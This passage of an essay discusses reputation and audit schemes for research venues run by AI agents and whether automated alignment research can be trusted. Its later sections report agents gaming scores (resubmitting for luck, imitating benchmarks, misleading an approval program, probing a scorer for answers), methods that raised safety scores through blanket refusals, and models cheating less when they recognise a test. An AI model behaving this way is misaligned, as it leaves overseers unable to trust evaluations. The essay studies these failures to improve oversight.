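An agent with a balance of 30 for one partner and 10 for another gives the first 75% of its trust and the second 25%. This *normalisation* prevents an agent from boosting a friend with an enormous rating, because every agent has only 100% to give.

Ratings should count for more when they come from trusted agents, so the method updates everyone's score *t* repeatedly until the scores settle:

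new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ + *a* *p*ⱼ

The last term is the trust given to the *pre-trusted peers*, a group the designers already have reason to trust. In every round, a share *a* of all trust goes back to this group, and *p*ⱼ is the fraction of that share that goes to agent *j*.

In this example, ten agents start with equal scores. Eight are honest, and the other two belong to one operator and rate only each other. The honest agents give 95% of their trust to one another and 5% to the pair, perhaps because one of them once wrote a decent review. The table shows the pair's share of all trust, first with no pre-trusted peers (*a* = 0) and then with the honest agents as pre-trusted peers and *a* = 0.2.

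| Rounds of multiplication | No pre-trusted peers | With pre-trusted peers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 10 | 52% | 17% |
| 50 | 94% | 17% |

Without pre-trusted peers, 5% of the honest agents' trust goes to the pair each round and none comes back, so the pair eventually has all of it. With pre-trusted peers, a fifth of all trust returns to honest agents each round, and the pair's share stops at 17%.

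The operator still gains from a second identity. If it ran only one agent, which received the same 5% and divided its own trust among the honest agents, that agent's score would settle at 3.8%. If the 5% instead went to the first of two agents that rate only each other, the first agent's score would settle at 9.3%, although nobody outside the pair rates it any higher. *Web3Recommend* (2023) notes this remaining weakness in EigenTrust. In simulations of a related method, *Flow-based reputation* (2012) found that having more pre-trusted users made Sybil attacks less effective, but a venue still has to choose those users well.

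### Which scores can resist false identities

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that this weakness is not limited to EigenTrust. A reputation system is *symmetric* if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are. As Traupman summarises the result, every symmetric system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

An attacker can create a false identity for every member of the network and have the false identities rate each other exactly as the real members do. The copy of the most trusted member then has the same position in the pattern of ratings as the original. A symmetric system has to give both the same score, so the attacker now controls an identity with the highest score.

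According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), Cheng and Friedman also proved that certain *asymmetric* systems, which measure trust from a particular starting point, can resist the attack. One version treats ratings as links, each with a limited capacity, and scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it from the reader. If the only link from honest agents to an operator's identities can carry 2 units, none of those identities can score above 2, however highly they rate each other.

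A thousand identities with a score of 2 each could still outvote everyone else if the venue added up their votes. Stannat and colleagues propose stronger requirements for resisting attacks that gain from using many identities. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) builds on a method called MeritRank, which follows random chains of ratings outward from the reader and reduces trust with each step. Identities far from any real contribution get very little trust.

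In practice, a venue can't expect a neutral ranking calculated from its agents' opinions of one another to withstand an attack. The venue has to start from someone it trusts for other reasons, or from facts that don't depend on ratings.

### Audited outcomes and honest forecasts

Citations and votes are both ratings. An operator can give its own work 300 citations by publishing ten papers that each cite 30 of its earlier ones. Even honest votes may reflect little besides shared taste, since AI referees agree with each other far more than with people.

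A score built on audits is much harder to inflate. A thousand friendly identities won't make a false claim pass a competent replication that the operator doesn't control. But audits accumulate slowly. At a venue that audits a random tenth of its papers, an author needs about 100 papers to collect ten audits.

Scoring the reviewers as well gets more out of each audit. Each reviewer could state the probability, *q*, that a paper would pass an audit. If the venue then audits the paper, the reviewer receives a penalty of

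(*q* − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is the *Brier score*, an example of a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that reviewers do best on average by stating what they really believe. If a reviewer's true belief is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and this is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A reviewer who is 70% confident expects a penalty of 0.21 for writing 70%, 0.25 for writing 50%, and 0.30 for writing 100%.

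The scoring rule affects whether reviewers report what they believe. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, a reviewer who believed an outcome was 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by writing 70% and only 0.30 by writing 100%, and would therefore exaggerate. Paying only the top few reviewers on a leaderboard also encourages exaggeration, because cautious forecasts rarely win.

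Reviewers should earn rewards only for forecasting better than someone who knows just the share of papers that are sound. If that share is 20%, a reviewer who forecasts 20% for every paper without reading any gets an average penalty of 0.16. The referee in the earlier example, who accepts 60% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, could forecast 43% for the papers it accepts and 11% for the rest, which would give an average penalty of 0.14. The gap is small, so a venue needs many audits to distinguish a fairly useful reviewer from one who always forecasts the overall share.

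The venue should collect all the reviewers' forecasts before showing them to one another, or reviewers will copy each other. It also has to audit some rejected papers. Otherwise nobody finds out that a far too harsh reviewer rejected sound papers, and that reviewer's reputation never suffers.

### Earning the right to publish

MoltJournal, the preprint server that Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, already requires agents to earn publishing credits by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Torres reports that the server has no editor-in-chief and that software enforces its five rules. The server also keeps a downloadable public log of submissions, referees' reviews and editors' decisions.

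The credits are a kind of dues, and they are better than a fee because the newcomer's work is useful to others. But they look like a weak deterrent. The Journal of Agent Research paid just under four cents for a review, so if a credit took three reviews, an operator with a ruined reputation could start again for about 12 cents.

An adequate review can also be wrong, and an editor judging it when it comes in can't know whether the paper's results will hold up. The public log is more promising. If somebody replicates a sample of MoltJournal's papers next year, they can use the log to check which reviewers were right, even though the venue didn't score them at the time.

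### Competing for computing power

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) proposes a system that gives agents something more valuable to lose. Its research agents compete for limited computing power. A person called the mayor issues a call for proposals with a topic, a budget and a deadline. Lead agents, which have lasting identities, each submit a proposal or decline with reasons. Three AI judges score the proposals separately, one on method, one on value for money and one on boldness, and the best proposals receive grants.

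Judges evaluate proposals before the work is done, so a laboratory keeps its full grant even if its result is negative. Agents called skeptics can apply for grants to replicate or refute other laboratories' results, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. An agent's reputation depends on the success of its projects. If judges can see agents' reputations, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff, because early winners would otherwise keep winning whether or not they were better.

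The team has run this design with about ten thousand agents. Laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen received grants. One laboratory reported that growing a language model from a smaller trained one reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power than training from scratch. Several others tested the claim without contacting each other and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it.

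That disagreement shows why reputations should depend on verified outcomes. If the system had recorded the 30% saving as a success on the day of the report, the laboratory would have gained an advantage in the next round from a result still in dispute. Asaria and colleagues have yet to decide whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success. If negative results don't count, agents trying to protect their records will avoid risky questions or overstate their results.

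Two incidents in the trial bear on identity. In one, a small call drew nearly a hundred proposals because writing them takes an agent so little effort. In the other, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. Each agent had a stable name, but this did not keep their achievements separate. A log signed by the machine that ran the experiment would have shown whose it was.

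The team has not yet compared this arrangement with a simpler one that uses the same amount of computing. But a laboratory that lost its standing here would lose access to the one thing it can't create for itself, which is far more serious than losing a few reviews.

### How large a penalty has to be

How much an author needs to have at stake depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a venue audits 10% of its papers at random and that an audit catches 70% of false ones. A false paper then has a 7% chance of exposure. If the operator gains *G* from publishing it, keeps the gain whatever happens, and pays a penalty *P* if caught, cheating loses money on average when

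0.07 × *P* > *G*

or when *P* is more than about 14 times *G*. For a gain of $50, the penalty has to exceed $714.

| Share of papers audited | Chance of catching a false paper | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 29 times the gain |
| 10% | 7% | 14 times the gain |
| 30% | 21% | 4.8 times the gain |
| 100% | 70% | 1.4 times the gain |

Taking back the gain from a false paper that is caught helps only slightly at low audit rates. At a 10% audit rate, it reduces the multiple from 14.3 to 13.3, because 93% of false papers go uncaught.

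Expulsion alone is a poor substitute for a penalty. An operator who publishes only false papers under one name will, on average, have published about 14 by the time an audit catches one. If a new name is free, the operator can then start again. The venue can respond by auditing everything the operator has published. That would expose about nine of the 13 earlier papers, so the operator would face about ten penalties instead of one.

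Large penalties also fall on some honest authors, because audits are sometimes wrong. If an audit wrongly fails 10% of sound papers, an honest author has a 1% chance of a $714 penalty on each paper, an average loss of about $7. The venue could require a second, independent audit before it penalises anyone. This lowers the chance of exposing a false paper from 7% to 4.9%, so the penalty has to rise to about $1,020. But an honest author's average loss falls to about $1, which seems worth the cost of repeating a few audits.

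### Who pays

An agent has no money of its own to forfeit, and its operator can replace it if it is disgraced. Resnik and colleagues argue that people must be accountable for what research agents do because current agents are not moral agents. In their view, agents neither understand moral duties nor have their own motivation to fulfil them. The people who use agents should supervise them, disclose what the agents did, and afterwards answer questions, correct errors and respond to allegations of misconduct.

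They consider the objection that this is too harsh, since a professor does not usually take full blame for a student's misconduct. But the student can take the blame, whereas if no person answers for an AI agent, nobody is accountable for what it does. They have also argued that using AI to conduct research without reviewing the output is reckless, and US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness, even when the misconduct was not deliberate.

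Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems can't answer for a paper but argues that authorship in the sciences doesn't require the ability to do so. One possible reform would make each author responsible only for their own intellectual contribution.

A penalty deters false papers only if it falls on someone who can decide not to submit them and who would mind being penalized. At present that is the operator, whatever name appears under the title, so a venue doesn't have to settle who counts as an author.

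Human reviewers have begun to ask for such a person too. Hullman and Siddiq (2026), in *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, invite reviewers to decline papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated, because they can no longer assume that the authors chose the claims and will defend them. They admit that prose is an imperfect sign of whether authors stand behind their claims, and they want venues to provide better assurance before sending papers out for review.

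A deposit is the simplest way to impose the penalty, since the venue doesn't have to pursue anyone for the money. At $714 per paper, however, it would exclude many honest operators and barely trouble a rich company, much as Friedman and Resnick found with entry fees. A venue could accept a smaller deposit from operators with long audited records, since they would also lose the value of those records if caught cheating. It could also audit newcomers' papers more often, so that a smaller penalty would deter them. If it audited every paper, a deposit of about $72 would be enough to deter cheating that gains an operator $50.

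With certificates that each person can obtain only once, operators could remain anonymous and still lose their place for good. Under any arrangement, an operator who reports an error before anyone else finds it should lose little or nothing. Otherwise the penalty gives operators a reason to keep quiet about errors they find.

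## Whether automated alignment research would fail in the same way

Audits, deposits and track records work only if someone can eventually find out whether a paper was right. That is often difficult in *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI agents have begun to do this research. Developers may rely on the results when deciding whether a new model is safe to release, so a convincing mistake could do far more harm than one in most other fields.

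### Agents that reduced ten measured failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get harmful help from a model that would normally refuse).

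Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, write a training program, run it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and receive a score. The agents shared their results and code. They could not use answers written by Claude or any larger model as training data, so they couldn't teach the small model to copy a better one.

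Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and then took the geometric mean of the shares. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 20%, although the ordinary average is 28%. A method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero, so agents had little to gain from mastering a single test.

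Chen and colleagues then checked the best methods in four ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Conversations with an AI auditor that invents new scenarios | Less bad behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length |
| The same training on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The improvement remained |
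| Tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions | No drop large enough to fail the check |

The last check was weak. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that in a longer version of the study, scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check could catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

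The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose each idea, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. This luck doesn't carry over to a new benchmark, so the results on unseen tests are better evidence than the leaderboard.

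Using several benchmarks was important. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means it made the model worse. Teams that worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem, and some of their methods raised the score by making the model refuse nearly everything. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

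Refusals were also a problem in a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, where the agents worked on ten failures at once. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the system rejected it because the resulting model refused too many ordinary requests. Without that check, the agents would have reported more than twice the safety gain and delivered a less useful model.

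In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 chose the best version by its score on that same audit.

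An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a winning method. The true number may be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cheating, and the model that confirmed these cases was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.

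### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a problem closer to a central worry about advanced AI. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. The experiment imitates this with a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The aim is for the student to do as well as if it had learned from correct answers, and the measure is

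performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. If the student reaches 75% with only the teacher's help, it has recovered 0.75 of the 20-point gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Opus 4.6 agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days, for about $18,000.

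The agents never received the correct answers, and a separate server did the scoring. But they could submit as often as they liked, and across the three tasks in the study they found several ways to exploit this or the data:

- They trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest model.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.
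- On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they didn't need the teacher.
- On a coding task, they ran the programs to find out which ones worked.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. The team used the chat task for its main result because it was harder to exploit.

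The results on other tasks were mixed. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, and a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

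Testing a method on unseen problems can fail to reveal that it relies on a shortcut. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on a separate set of problems, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### When the score stands in for something else

Both experiments gave the agents a number to raise. A developer most needs to know how often a future model will act against people's intentions when it has a real chance to do harm, but nobody can measure that safely in advance.

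Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal workings. Somebody then has to judge what this evidence implies about the model's behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice.

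Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies each look for signs that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes all of them, and a dangerous one passes each with probability one third. If the studies are independent, ten passes have a likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in favor of the model being safe. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous could lower that to about 0.0004%.

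Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a mistaken assumption that would let any dangerous model pass them all. A dangerous model then has just over a 10% chance of passing everything. The ratio drops to just under 10, so the reader should lower the suspicion only to about 2.4%. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would barely change that.

Shared mistakes are more likely when agents do the research, because the author, the referee and the subject of a study may all be related models. In the main study by Chen and colleagues, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted the audits and judged them. The models they trained came from other companies, which reduces the risk. But when Sonnet 5 trained Opus 4.8, the researcher and its subject were both Claude models.

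In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because a developer might release a dangerous model based on a false reassurance before anyone finds the error. In a milder case, Anthropic's report on its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were not catastrophic, so the company could revise its estimate, but a correction would come too late if the first clear sign of a mistake were a catastrophe.

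### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line telling it that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

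A difference that large could make a safety test unreliable. Suppose an evaluator approves any model that doesn't cheat in 20 independent runs. A model that cheats 34% of the time would pass about once in 4,000 attempts. If the same model recognises the test and cheats only 7% of the time during it, it would pass 23% of the time, even though it still cheats 34% of the time elsewhere.

Developers report the problem in their *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that the new Astra model showed more signs of recognising evaluations, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In September, OpenAI had amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI has also written that awareness of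 tests has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Chen and colleagues sensibly rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being tested. Otherwise, an agent could have got a better score by teaching the model to spot audits. But this check works only if the awareness shows in some way. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words.

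The agents doing the research may recognise tests too. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be in an evaluation. A low rate of cheating in a closely monitored experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if it believed nobody was checking.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could trust such agents. He distinguishes between evaluating an *output*, such as a paper, and evaluating the *process* that produced it. A referee who looks for mistakes in a proof is evaluating the output, while someone who trusts the proof because its author is careful and honest is evaluating the process.

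Most evaluation combines checking the work with judging whoever produced it. People usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do good research, so they can get by with imperfect checks of the colleague's papers. They have less evidence of an AI agent's intentions, so they need stronger checks of its output. Where they can't check the output well, they have to predict the agent's behavior from how it acts on tasks they can check, or from studies of its internal workings.

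Carlsmith's main worry is that these evaluations will fail. An agent could be capable of excellent alignment research and have no hidden aims, yet produce poor work because nobody can tell good research from bad well enough to train it. It might exploit a flawed measure, tell its reviewers what they want to hear, or write papers they don't know how to judge.

The risk depends on the kind of research. Some projects try to improve a measured score, as both Anthropic experiments did. Others are like ordinary experimental science, in which researchers interpret results and then test those interpretations with more experiments. Carlsmith worries most about *conceptual* research, such as working out how a future system might become dangerous or whether an overall safety plan makes sense. Often researchers can't test the answer by experiment before people have to act on it. They can only think and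 argue, and people have disagreed for centuries under those conditions in philosophy and politics.

An agent with hidden aims could behave well whenever people were watching, so evidence about its process would lose much of its value. People would then need to check its output closely enough to catch deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith thinks such checks are more realistic for experiments and mathematics than for conceptual work.

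Carlsmith also offers the best reason for optimism, that much alignment research *is* ordinary experiment. People have a fairly good record of judging experimental science, and developers have strong commercial reasons to get better at judging AI work in fields like biology. Agents could do the experimental part first, then help test ways of evaluating conceptual work. The plan is reasonable, although Carlsmith warns that the improvements from other fields might come too late. Experiments also involve many small judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check the file name.

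Another reply is that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Wen and colleagues say that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. This is encouraging, but they had not foreseen any of the ways their agents would exploit the scoring. It is easier to understand how a method works than to establish that its high score means what it appears to mean. Wen and colleagues also expect that agents rewarded only for results will produce ideas that are harder to verify.

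Human alignment research also has weak checks. Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing work is any good. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors of the same sort, but they argue that agents' errors will be harder to find because agents make unfamiliar mistakes, produce far more work and learn to satisfy reviewers. These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in each kind of research. Planting errors in both would be a good way to find out.

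### What the checks could establish about deception

The example here is the claim that *this training method removes deception*. Chen and colleagues define deception as stating something the model knows to be false under pressure from a prompt. The agents worked on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one method, they collected the model's answers to neutral questions, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. The method also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a stated fact was true, so that the model would learn to react to the falsehood and not to the wording.

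In the audits, an AI judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more deception. The untrained model averaged 7.5. The winning method reduced this to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, at 5.4. It is therefore wrong to say that the winning method "removes" deception. The evidence shows that it reduces measured deception in a small model, but a developer would want to know whether it will prevent deception in the next large model.

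Good provenance could establish much about the narrow claim. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, and the system froze the text before any results came in. With a full log, a reader can also see how many methods the agents tried, who or what wrote the training data, and which models acted as judges. But if a judge mistakes cautious wording for honesty, the scores will be wrong even if the log records them accurately.

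Replication could show whether the reduction is real. Another team could repeat the training with new seeds, write its own scenarios, use an auditor and a judge from different companies, and have people grade a sample of the conversations. If deception still fell, few readers would doubt the narrow claim that the training reduces it. Repeating the work on many models would show how widely the method helps.

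Showing that deception was even rare would take a great many tests. If a trained model never deceived anyone in 3,000 varied scenarios, a reader could be 95% confident that its rate of deception was below 0.1% in scenarios of that kind. A service with a million such conversations a day could still produce up to 1,000 deceptions in that time. This limit also doesn't hold if the model recognised the tests, and nobody can replicate a result on a future model before that model exists.

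Formal proof has a smaller role. A proof could show that the scoring program calculates what it should, or that a training procedure has some mathematical property under stated assumptions. To prove that a model never deceives, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a computer, including what the model believes and what would mislead a person. If the definition were poor, the theorem could be true but useless. Even with a good definition, the proof would have to cover an enormous number of possible conversations.

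Adversarial review suits this claim well because a single clear counterexample would disprove "removes". A critic could submit a neutral prompt that the trained model answers correctly and a pressured prompt that it answers falsely. A program could rerun both, and a person could confirm that the second answer was a lie and not a change of subject. If a large bounty stayed unclaimed after a serious search, that would be good evidence that such cases were hard to find. It would be weaker evidence about a future model that could deceive in ways its critics did not recognise.

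Critics also need access to the model and the freedom to publish. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. METR published this finding, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post first, so readers can't know whether an outside critic could have published a more damaging one.

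Reputation is a form of Carlsmith's process-focused evaluation. If 20 of an agent's earlier methods had held up in independent tests, its next claim about deception in a small model would deserve more confidence. But those successes would all come from tasks with checkable outcomes. They would be much weaker evidence of its judgement on the broader claim, because nobody would know how often it had been right about models that didn't yet exist. A financial penalty wouldn't help much either, since no deposit would cover the harm from a dangerous release.

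Together, these checks could make the narrow claim about as trustworthy as a good result in any experimental science. The broader claim would still depend on an argument that the next model resembles the tested ones, and on people's ability to judge that argument.

### A journal run by people

The Alignment Journal, open since October 2026, leaves those judgements mainly to people, with limited AI assistance. It publishes research on understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, has a senior editorial board of eight researchers, and pays its reviewers. Each published paper comes with a summary of its reviews, from which readers can learn what the referees found convincing and what they doubted. This is especially useful for conceptual work, where acceptance alone would not show most of the disagreement.

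Agents' scores would not be enough to judge several of the papers under review. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, for example, uses a mathematical model to study when training against an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe. A proof-checking program could confirm the theorems, but a referee has to judge whether the model resembles real training closely enough to matter.

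Human review has its own weaknesses. The journal pays reviewers a bonus for finishing early, which rewards speed rather than accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that human experts can share a mistaken assumption. The journal could address both problems by asking reviewers for forecasts that later experiments might test and paying a further bonus to those whose forecasts prove correct.

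Finding enough reviewers will be harder. The journal's home page lists four papers under review that need nine reviewers in total, and only three have been found. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote 1,601 short papers. At two reviewers each, those papers would need 3,202 human reviews. People would therefore have to leave most such papers to automated checks and save their own time for the few claims that a decision to release a model depends on.
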